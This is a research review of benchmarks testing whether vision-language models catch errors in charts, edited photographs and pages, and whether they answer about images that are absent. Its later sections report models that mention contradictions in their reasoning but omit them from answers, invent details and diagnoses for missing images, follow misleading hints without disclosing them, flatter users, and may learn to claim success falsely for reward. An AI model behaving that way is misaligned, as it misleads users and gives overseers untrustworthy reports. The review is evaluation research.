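The team also removed all the figures and tested the models on 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, perhaps because the figures had been distracting it. Recall for o3 fell from 34.6% to 25.7%, probably because it had used the figures to understand the paper.

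### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 95 instead of 0, a rise from 96 to 98 looks like a tripling. Other common faults are slices or bars that don't match their values in size, 3D effects that distort sizes, uneven steps on an axis, and axes that run backwards.

Chart studies are the best source of false-alarm rates because some include many correct charts. For *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts, 31% of which were not misleading. The misleading charts came from earlier collections and from online communities that make fun of bad charts, while the correct ones came from a Reddit forum for good charts. The team also generated 57,665 charts from real data, 39% of them correct. The prompt defined 12 possible faults, and the model had to identify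 which, if any, each chart had.

The study reports accuracy, precision and recall for each model, and the false-alarm rates and d′ below follow from those.

| Model and charts | Misleading charts it called misleading | Correct charts it called misleading | Misleading charts with exactly the right fault named | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, real | 94.3% | 39% | 53.6% | 1.9 |
| o3, real | 90.1% | 31% | 58.8% | 1.8 |
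| GPT-4.1, generated | 77.4% | 51% | 42.7% | 0.7 |
| o3, generated | 69.2% | 34% | 44.3% | 0.9 |

On the real charts, GPT-4.1 missed very few misleading ones, but its detection rate was only 53.6% because a detection required naming exactly the right faults. It also objected to 39% of the correct charts. If one chart in ten were misleading, only about 21% of its objections would be justified.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B classified 95.9% of the real misleading charts as misleading, more than any other model, but it also classified about 76% of the correct charts as misleading. It identified exactly the right fault in 4.8% of cases.

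Tonglet and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4.1's mistakes, 30 from each collection. In 27, the model had misapplied a definition. For instance, it labelled a chart with several lines "dual axis", a flaw that requires two separate vertical scales. It misjudged the size of bars and slices in 10 of the 30 mistakes on real charts, and misread the axis in 14 of the 30 on generated ones, especially when the axis had many tick marks. Some of the disagreement with the labels isn't the model's fault, since the people who labelled the Reddit charts, all of whom had doctorates, agreed only moderately on which flaw a chart had.

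A simple program can do part of this job with far fewer false alarms. The team wrote one that checks a chart's axis values against fixed rules. When the program was given the true values for generated charts, 99.7% of its objections were correct, but it found only about half of the misleading charts because its rules cover six of the 12 faults. When another model had to read the axis values off real charts, the program found just 20.4% of the misleading ones.

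### When the numbers are right and the argument is wrong

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 that contained a chart. Earlier researchers had classed half of them as misleading. This part of the study was an open check, because Blasilli and Angelini told the model that the chart "may or may not be misleading" and asked it to decide, although they describe the test as unprompted.

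The results were poor. The study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance. GPT-5.4 had the highest value, 0.231, and the average over all 16 models was 0.113. A second run with a slightly different follow-up task gave similar values. When half of the items are misleading, the coefficient depends on the share D of misleading charts that the model objects to and the share F of correct ones:

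coefficient = (D − F) ÷ √((D + F) × (2 − D − F))

The square root is never greater than 1, so D exceeds F by no more than the coefficient. GPT-5.4 therefore objected to misleading charts at most 23 percentage points more often than to correct ones, and it judged at most 62% of the tweets correctly. The difference was about 55 points for GPT-4.1 on the real charts of Tonglet and colleagues.

These results are weak evidence that a newer model is worse at reading charts, because the two tests covered different faults. Many of the tweets had a properly drawn chart but a bad argument, such as one that picked a few convenient countries or treated a coincidence as a cause. Tonglet and colleagues deliberately left such cases out. Their prompt also defined the faults to look for, which Blasilli and Angelini's did not. Whether a tweet misleads is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the disagreement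 with the labels may be reasonable.

Blasilli and Angelini mapped the models' explanations by similarity of meaning, and those for misleading and non-misleading tweets formed a single dense cluster. The models gave much the same reasons for objecting to sound charts as to misleading ones, so a user couldn't have told from the explanation which objections to believe.

Giving the model a list of faults has its own drawbacks. *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* (2024) tried nine prompts on four models and extended the list from five faults to 21. Tonglet and colleagues note that detection accuracy in that study fell as the list grew. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also points out that users would give a model such a list only if they already suspected something. When models were simply asked about the data, their accuracy on misleading charts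 fell on average to the level of random guessing (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, 2025).

### Planted and real errors compared

| Test | Where the errors come from | Items with errors | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Planted | 534 images | None |
| Selch and colleagues | Found by peer reviewers | 384 contradictions | None |
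| Son and colleagues | Admitted by the authors | 83 papers | None |
| Tonglet and colleagues, real charts | Collected from the web | 69% of 2,604 charts | 31% |
| Tonglet and colleagues, generated charts | Planted | 61% of 57,665 charts | 39% |
| Blasilli and Angelini | Posted on social media | 1,168 tweets | 1,168 tweets |

Selch and colleagues argue that planted errors are often obvious and unlike real ones. This is plausible, but the test scores are only weak evidence for it. o1 found 51% of the planted errors in MMIR, and GPT-5 and Gemini, in free answers, found roughly half of the real errors that reviewers had identified. GPT-5 and Gemini are newer than o1 and were given the relevant excerpts, which suggests that the real errors were harder to find. But the material in the two tests also differs in many other ways.

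GPT-4.1 and o3 were tested on both real and generated charts, and both did better on the real ones. Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, where models checked charts against 57 design rules. The models were given each chart's code instead of a picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.68 on generated charts and 0.74 on real ones, and the other six models also did better on the real ones. However, the real charts broke only 16 of the 57 rules, and those may simply have been easier to check.

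The way people collect real errors probably explains much of this. A chart ends up on a forum for ugly charts because its fault is glaring, and the chart and the comments on it may also have been in a model's training data. The correct charts came from a different forum, so they may look more professional in general, and a model could use that as a clue. The errors in SPOT are less obvious, because the papers' authors, and in many cases the reviewers, had missed them.

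The amount of material seems to affect detection more than whether the error is real. In PRISMM-Bench, GPT-5's score for the same errors fell from 63.8% to 46.9% when it received the whole paper. In SPOT, where models also received whole papers but had no answer options to choose from, the best model found about a fifth of the errors.

Tests with planted errors are better for finding out what causes a miss, while tests with real errors are better for estimating what a checker would catch in practice, provided that the collection resembles the user's own documents. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other. Tonglet and colleagues trained a small program on their generated charts, and it identified the right fault in 69.5% of new generated charts but only 12.3% of real ones.

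MMIR, PRISMM-Bench and SPOT have no error-free controls, so they can't give a false-alarm rate. SPOT comes closest because it counts false reports, but only in papers that contain an error. Yan and colleagues could also have shown the models the 521 original pages and slides that they edited for their test. For the 59 SPOT errors that led to a correction, a corrected version of the text or figure presumably exists. A test that used both versions would have real errors and matched controls.

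## Tests with pictures that contradict what the model expects

Researchers test whether a model answers from the image or from its learned expectation by changing one feature of a familiar thing and asking about that feature. For example, they might show the model a photograph of a dog with five legs and ask how many legs it has. The answer "five" must come from the picture, "four" is what someone would say without looking, and "six" is a miscount. The bias rate is the share of answers that match the expected but wrong number.

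Researchers usually ask about the unaltered picture too. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) describes this paired design and uses the original to check that the model can answer the question. This check is weak because the expected answer is also correct for the original, so a model can get it right without using the picture. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary pictures with random noise and asked models common-sense questions about them. The models still got more than 95% right on average.

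Suitable pictures are hard to make because image generators also tend to produce the usual version. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the normal four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 36.4% of the candidate pictures for counting questions were usable, compared with 88.9% for questions about colour. Some of the others were rejected only for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

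### Photographs with a part removed

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 118 photographs of objects missing an expected part, such as an aeroplane without its horizontal stabiliser (the small wings at the tail). They took the photographs themselves or hand-picked them from the internet. They removed most of the parts with Google's image editor, Nano Banana 2, and the rest with an eraser tool, then discarded edits that had failed or looked unnatural.

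Each model had to write out its reasoning and then say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. For the originals, either of the first two answers counted as correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Originals: part visible (correct) | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |
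| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6 | 27.1 | 2.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 24.6 | 16.9 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 46.6 | 0.8 | 52.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 29.7 | 22.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |

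Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the original photographs and worst on the edited ones. But it was the least likely to call a missing part "clearly visible". Most of its wrong answers were "hard to see", which gives the user a reason to look again. Qwen 3.5 Flash was correct about as often, but nearly all its wrong answers were "clearly visible".

Claude's low score may partly reflect a high threshold for saying that something is absent. It wrongly answered "not visible" for 1.7% of the original photographs, compared with 6.8% for GPT-5.2. We can measure how well each model told the originals from the photographs with missing parts by calculating d′, counting "not visible" as a report of a missing part. This gives about 2.0 for Claude, 1.7 for GPT-5.2 and 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude therefore did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on this measure, although it noticed fewer missing parts. However,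 the false-alarm rates represent only two photographs for Claude and eight for GPT-5.2, so this difference could easily be chance.

With 118 photographs, Claude's true rate on edited images could be from about 35% to 53%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 67% to 82%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the models in between is unreliable. Guo and colleagues built the set to show that the problem exists, and they don't claim to rank the models. They say larger and more varied tests are needed to establish how common the problem is and how much it matters in practice. They give no score for people answering the same questions.

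### Attempts at a remedy

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the models with outside evidence, a simulated report from an object detector, which is a program that searches images for a named thing. It always listed the part as not found, with low confidence. Every model was tested both with the report given before it answered and with the report given after a first answer, when it had to answer again. The figures show how often the models correctly answered "not visible".

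| Model | No report | Report before answering | Report after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
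| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |

The researchers call the improvement small, which seems too pessimistic. The average over the ten models rose from about 56% to 66% when the report came first and to 64% when it came second, and Qwen 3.5 Plus gained 25 points. However, a higher score doesn't show that a model saw any better, because the researchers used the report only with edited photographs, where it was always right. A model that repeated the report every time would have scored 100% but been wrong about every original.

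It also isn't obvious that a model should believe such a report. Guo and colleagues ran two real detectors on the same photographs. At its default setting, one of them, OWLv2, found the part in only 47.4% of the originals, and it correctly found nothing in 83.8% of the edited versions. If half of the photographs lack the part, the chance that it is really missing when OWLv2 finds nothing is

0.838 ÷ (0.838 + 0.526) ≈ 61%.

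For the other detector, YOLOE, the figure is about 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. The simulated detector was perfect, but the models had no way to verify that. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the models' strong expectation that the part is there, but some could instead come from reasonable doubt about the detector.

The team also let three models crop the image, change its brightness and contrast, or turn it into pure black and white. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus's stayed at 48.3%. In one case, a model cropped the photograph to an aeroplane's tail. The crop plainly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that its crop had cut the stabiliser off.

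More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 65.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 57.6% of the time at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. "Hard to see" answers rose from 8.5% to 22.0%, so the main effect of the extra reasoning may have been fewer definite answers.

Training on similar pictures also failed. In an earlier project on image generation, AI judges sometimes reported objects that the generator had left out. The project's NegAwareQwen-27B model had extra training to correct this problem, but it scored only 42.5%, below all ten other models tested. Guo and colleagues suggest that its training pictures were too easy or that the model was too small.

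### Extra legs and a fourth stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues mostly asked models to count. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on 1,392 images of seven kinds. The questions were worded neutrally, as in "How many legs does this animal have?", so they didn't suggest a wrong answer.

| Subject | What the researchers changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg | 2.1% |
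| Logos of car and shoe brands | Changed a signature element, such as the number of stripes | 6.1% |
| National flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.3% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece in the starting position | 26.3% |
| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Altered half of them so that the well-known answer was wrong | 50.9% |
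| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.4% |

All five models identified the subject and counted correctly every time on 66 unaltered pictures. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected one. This average somewhat overstates their performance, because the illusions were yes/no questions and half of those pictures were unaltered. Without the illusions, the average would be about 11%.

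The grids differ from the other pictures because the models can't have learned them in training. The number of dots or tally marks per cell rises towards the middle, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. For that cell, 43% of the answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. An expectation can therefore come from the picture itself. The same could happen with documents: if all the other rows in a table add up, a model might miss an error in the last one.

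Yes/no questions gave the same result. The models were right 25.1% of the time when asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about altered subjects, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Telling them to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help at all. o4-mini gained about two points when it could use image tools, but it used them for only 30% of the questions.

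### Newer tests and newer models

Those five models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. ContraSense, a 2026 test by Lin and colleagues, doesn't settle this, because the best model it tested was again GPT-4.1. It uses generated pictures of strange scenes, such as a gorilla living underwater or a burning ice cube, with six multiple-choice questions each. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% on the strange pictures and 86.1% on ordinary ones, while people scored 96.0% on the strange ones.

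A score of 60% is less bad than it sounds, because each picture gets the score of its worst answer, so one mistake in six questions reduces it to zero. If mistakes were independent, a score of 60% would mean that GPT-4.1 answered about 92% of the individual questions correctly, since 0.92 to the sixth power is about 0.6. If the mistakes clustered in a few pictures, its accuracy per question would be lower. GPT-4.1 also wrote the captions and questions for the test, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 45.5%, on objects in a state that contradicts their nature, like the burning ice.

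The best evidence on recent models comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). It tests models on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Most of the numbers are small, to make the counting itself easy. Sixteen models, 14 of them open, chose from four possible counts. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, while the open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures.

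People scored almost as well on the altered pictures (97.5%) as on the normal ones (98.9%), although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. These scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so an average individual would probably score somewhat lower.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for the main test. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points on average, but they didn't try this with the two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. An assistant that reasons before it answers might therefore do better than the models did in the main test.

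Removed parts misled the models much more often than added ones. The models gave the expected count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A missing leg is probably harder to notice than an extra tail because it leaves only background, and legs are often hidden in ordinary photographs. MissingBench, which only removes parts, may therefore be a particularly hard test.

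### Does the model miss the detail or override it?

The model may make these errors because it misses the detail and fills in what is usual, or because it detects the detail but still answers from its learned expectation. A user could fix the first problem with a sharper image or a crop, but that might not fix the second.

Alzahrani and colleagues note that 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the expected count, and take this as a sign that the models rely on prior knowledge more than on the image. The pattern does show that the models weren't miscounting at random. But a model that couldn't make out the legs at all would also answer "four", because that is the best guess for a dog.

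The two can also be a matter of degree. In a simple model of a rational guess,

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs, and the evidence the model gets from an image is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The odds of five legs are still only about 1 to 100, so the best answer is "four". If the evidence were 10 million times more likely with five legs, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favour of "five". A model can therefore give the expected answer because its expectation is very strong, because the evidence is weak, or both.

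Some results do suggest that models have trouble seeing the details. Vo, Dang and colleagues found 0.4% accuracy on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos, which usually take up more of the picture. The models also counted the stars on flags better than the stripes, which touch each other. But tripling the width of the images made little difference.

Other experiments show that some of the missing information reaches the model. Vo, Dang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of the models' image encoders. It gave the right number of legs 95.3% of the time, compared with about 2% for the models themselves. This is strong evidence that the image encoder doesn't lose the extra leg, but weaker evidence that the language model could have used the information, because the probe was trained for this one task and can also pick up side clues such as traces of editing.

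Alzahrani and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weights parts of its input, in two models. The parts to be counted received 35% more attention in one model and 20% more in the other when the answer was correct. When the researchers increased the attention to those parts, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points across 14 models, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each. Blurring everything except the parts, which makes the animal harder to recognise but adds no detail, raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation seems to come from the picture rather than the name.

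Each of these gains recovers only about a tenth of the 42-point drop. They show that expectation overrides available evidence in some cases, but not that this explains most errors. In the study by Vo, Dang and colleagues, removing the background had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 17% to 38%. But removing it can also make the detail easier to find, so the result fits both explanations.

In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by making the picture, the prompt and the model's learned expectation each point to a different answer. For example, the picture might show a drone with eight propellers while the prompt mentions six and drones normally have four. Depending on the model, 18% to 52% of the answers followed the learned expectation, and in all 11 open models this was more common than following the misleading prompt. The researchers first checked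 that each model could answer the question about a normal picture, but a model can pass that check from memory. In the main test, the answer that matched the learned expectation was also always option A. All eight models that Lin and colleagues examined chose A more often than they should have, although the scoring program in that study also counted unreadable answers as A. The shares for learned expectation in *VTK-Bench* may therefore be too high.

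Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for cases where a model correctly identifies the relevant details in an image but still answers incorrectly. One photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach. The model has to complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and separate questions test whether it can identify who is playing what. Five small open models completed the sentence correctly in 90% to 98% of the cases where they had answered all the separate questions correctly. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the text alone strongly suggested a wrong word.

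Learned expectations do sometimes override the image outright, but this was uncommon in that test, and Fang and colleagues say it's harder to observe in stronger models. However, their photographs showed ordinary scenes, and a five-legged dog conflicts with a much stronger expectation. The most plausible reading of all this evidence is that the models usually pick up some of the altered detail, but too little to overcome what they have learned, or they give it too little weight. It is still unclear how much improving image processing alone would help.

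### Why a wrong date is a different problem

In a missing-part test, the picture is right and the model's expectation is wrong, which is the reverse of a factual error. A model that always went by the picture would get a perfect score on the edited photographs in MissingBench, but it would never flag a map that shows Nigeria as landlocked. To catch that error, the model has to keep what it has learned about Nigeria's location separate from what the map shows. A low score on MissingBench therefore suggests that a model may read an incorrect map as the usual one, but a high score doesn't mean that it would notice the mistake.

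A wrong date is usually easy to read, but the model can catch the error only if it knows the right date. If a poster gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, nothing about the bridge or the digits looks unusual. Of the four steps to flagging an error, the missing-part test mainly covers seeing, while catching a wrong date depends on knowing and comparing. The model also has much weaker expectations about most dates than about the number of legs on a dog, so there may be no conflict for it to notice.

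Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, examined how often models answer questions about pictures wrongly because they don't know the facts. They asked four open models factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They first checked whether the model recognised the subject, by asking about the right name and three wrong ones. If the model recognised the subject but got the factual question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. They took a correct answer to mean that the model knew the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture, and a second wrong answer to mean that it didn't know the fact.

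| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it but did not know the fact | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Recognised it but recalled the fact only when given the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |

Not knowing the fact was usually the most common cause of failure. The best success rates were only 35% for the first group of subjects and 21% for the second, partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture. They caution that the categories describe how the models behaved in these checks and don't prove what caused each error. All four models are small, and larger ones would presumably know more.

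The same distinction applies to wrong labels. If a caption calls Mukden Palace the Forbidden City, a model has to recognise the building to catch the mistake. In one example from the study, a model shown Mukden Palace placed it in Beijing and, when asked, said it was the Forbidden City, so it would have approved the wrong caption. A sharper picture might help the model tell the two palaces apart, but only if it has learned how they differ.

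The missing-part test also never requires a model to judge that anything is wrong. The question names the part, and the answer "not visible" only describes the picture. A photograph of an aeroplane whose engines have been removed for repair is accurate, so an assistant that reported the missing engines as a factual error would raise a false alarm.

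## Tests in which nobody asks about the error

People who ask an assistant to summarise a slide or find a price on a webpage usually assume that the image is right, so they don't ask for a check. If the assistant doesn't mention a problem, they have little reason to look again. Unprompted tests copy this situation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with requests that didn't mention a problem with the image, and the best model raised the problem in 35% of cases.

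### Four kinds of hidden problem

The new test has 654 requests in four categories. It reuses some images from MMIR, the test with planted errors in webpages, slides and posters, which nearly the same team had built earlier.

| Category | Requests | Images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | Photographs of homes and offices | The user asks about the frying pan on a stove that has none |
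| Ambiguous reference | 82 | Everyday photographs | The user wants "the computer" put away, but the desk has two laptops |
| Contradiction | 272 | Edited pages from MMIR | The user asks for the brand of a lipstick whose title and packaging name different brands |
| Infeasible request | 158 | Scenes generated by GPT-4o | The user asks how to get a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow |

OpenAI's o1 drafted the requests, and human reviewers kept 654 of 1,593 proposals. They rejected any request that revealed the problem and any problem that was trivial or open to dispute. Of the four categories, the contradictions are the closest to a factual error in an image.

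The team then asked yes/no questions about the same problems. If an object was missing, the model had to say whether it was in the scene. If the page contained a contradiction, the model had to say whether there was one that affected the task. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of problems the model raised unprompted, and the second is its score on the yes/no questions.

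| Model | Missing object | Ambiguity | Contradiction | Infeasible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.2 → 96.5 | 37.8 → 97.6 | 25.4 → 75.4 | 41.8 → 78.5 | 31.5 → 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 → 90.1 | 37.0 → 95.1 | 32.4 → 28.7 | 31.6 → 89.8 | 35.4 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0 → 96.5 | 42.7 → 18.3 | 18.8 → 3.3 | 10.8 → 75.9 | 22.5 → 43.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.9 → 50.0 | 14.6 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 45.2 | 17.7 → 87.3 | 16.7 → 61.2 |
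| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8.5 → 31.0 | 29.3 → 76.8 | 8.5 → 39.0 | 5.1 → 25.9 | 10.2 → 38.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8.5 → 91.5 | 9.8 → 74.4 | 9.6 → 2.9 | 1.9 → 67.1 | 7.5 → 46.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but often fail to detect that a request requires them. o3's results fit this conclusion well. It mentioned only a quarter of the contradictions unprompted, but answered "yes" for three-quarters of them when asked.

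GPT-4o apparently missed most of the 272 contradictions altogether, so encouraging it to speak up would have helped little. It raised 88 unprompted and recognised 78 when asked, a difference that could be due to chance. In MMIR, where the instructions told it to look for errors, it had also found about a third of them.

The unprompted score for contradictions is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because every request depended on the conflicting detail. A question about a lipstick's brand directs the model to the two conflicting brand names, but a model asked to summarize the page may never compare them.

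### What the yes/no questions can't show

Every image in the test came with a problem, so the right answer was always "no" for missing objects and infeasible requests, and always "yes" for ambiguity and contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.5% on missing objects and 75.9% on infeasible requests, but only 18.3% on ambiguity and 3.3% on contradictions. Its high score on missing objects may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "no".

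o3 scored at least 75% in all four categories, so a habit of giving one answer can't explain its results. But it may have taken each question as a sign of trouble, and without tests on the original pages, it's impossible to tell how much of its 75% on contradictions comes from finding them.

The unprompted scores have a different weakness. The grader, o1-mini, was given the request and the model's response, but not the image or a description of the flaw. It therefore couldn't detect when a model reported a contradiction that wasn't there and missed the real one. Some of the 88 contradictions credited to GPT-4o may be false reports of this kind.

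### Problems that the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

To find out whether the models noticed more than they reported, Yan and colleagues had them write their reasoning and final answer separately, then graded each part. GPT-4o mentioned 44.5% of the contradictions in its reasoning but only 7.0% in its answer. For o3, the figures were 40.8% and 5.9%. So for at least 37% of the contradictions, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that something didn't match but left it out of its answer. In the lipstick example, some models noted both brand names but gave only one as their answer.

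The four small models showed no such gap overall. They rarely mentioned a problem even in their reasoning. Qwen did so for 12.5% of the contradictions and the other three for less than 2%.

This is good evidence that a model can detect an error without flagging it in its answer, but weaker evidence about why. Yan and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions makes the models less likely to object. They didn't vary the training, however, and the response format offers a simpler explanation, since a model that has already written its doubts in the reasoning may give only the brand name in the final answer. Splitting the response did reduce the share of all problems that GPT-4o's answers raised, from 35.4% in an ordinary response to 17.7%. A user who read both parts would have seen many of the warnings, but many assistants collapse or hide the reasoning, and their users would see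 only the brand name.

It can also be hard to say what counts as silence. When the user wanted "the computer" put away, GPT-4o noted in its reasoning that there were several laptops, then explained how to shut down each one. Yan and colleagues present this as a failure to ask which laptop the user meant, but their grading instructions accept a response that covers all the possible objects.

### Questions about an image that isn't there

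Removing an image is a useful way to test whether an assistant will object, because noticing that the image is missing takes no skill at reading pictures. For *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, but kept the questions the same. o3 still gave confident answers about the non-existent charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

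Later models didn't keep up this improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer in about 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in far more. These figures may not be directly comparable with those for GPT-5, which count confident answers rather than attempts.

The December test separated questions with strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", from questions with looser ones.

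| Model | Strict rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. The 35-point difference between the two columns supports this, because a reply limited to an integer can't include "I don't see a chart". Strict rules can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 also made up an answer more than half the time under the looser rules. The strict rules also had no effect on GPT-5.1, which evidently broke the format when it had to. Users who want to hear about errors are still better off avoiding requests like "reply with the total only".

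In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour with a wider range of questions. They asked about images in 20 fields, from medicine to everyday scenes, without sending the images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these models described details of the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that are common in model testing, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5's 9% in OpenAI's test is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to other questions.

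The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they hadn't attached. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A user whose photograph of a patch of skin fails to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

These models seem to accept the premise of the question. A user who writes "What does this X-ray show?" implies that there is an X-ray, and the model answers as if there were one. Another experiment in the study supports this interpretation. The models scored markedly lower on the same questions when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked them to guess. The image was missing in both cases, so only the wording can explain the difference.

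### What training rewards

Developers say training partly explains this readiness to answer. Reasoning models learn by trial and reward, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may learn to be overconfident or to claim success falsely to get a high reward. If a training question has a checkable answer, a guess sometimes earns the reward, while replying that the image is missing may earn nothing.

Public benchmarks give developers a similar incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most rank models by accuracy, so a model that guesses looks better than one that admits uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking Mini 52%. Training can evidently change this behaviour a great deal, although SimpleQA contains no images.

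Agreeing with the user is a related habit, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter and agree with people too much. The company reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5 on prompts designed to bring them out. It also notes that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, so a developer that trains on users' approval has some reason to tolerate it. These general evaluations don't show how often a model goes along with a user's mistaken description of an image.

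### When a hint points to the wrong answer

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models trust a suggestion over a picture. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions, such as what colour an eight-sided shape was, and added a hint supporting a wrong option. The hint was a written suggestion, a mark on the image, or both. The image still contained everything needed for the right answer.

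The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a hint. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 50 such questions about shapes. With misleading marks on the image, it chose the wrong colour that the marks indicated in 44 of them, and in 40 of those it never mentioned the marks. When the researchers added a misleading sentence, it was wrong in 49, but its explanation left out both hints in only six. An explanation that mentions a hint is therefore not evidence that the model resisted it.

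In another version, the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be mistaken. Qwen still chose the wrong colour in 43 of 49 cases, although it now usually mentioned the suggestion.

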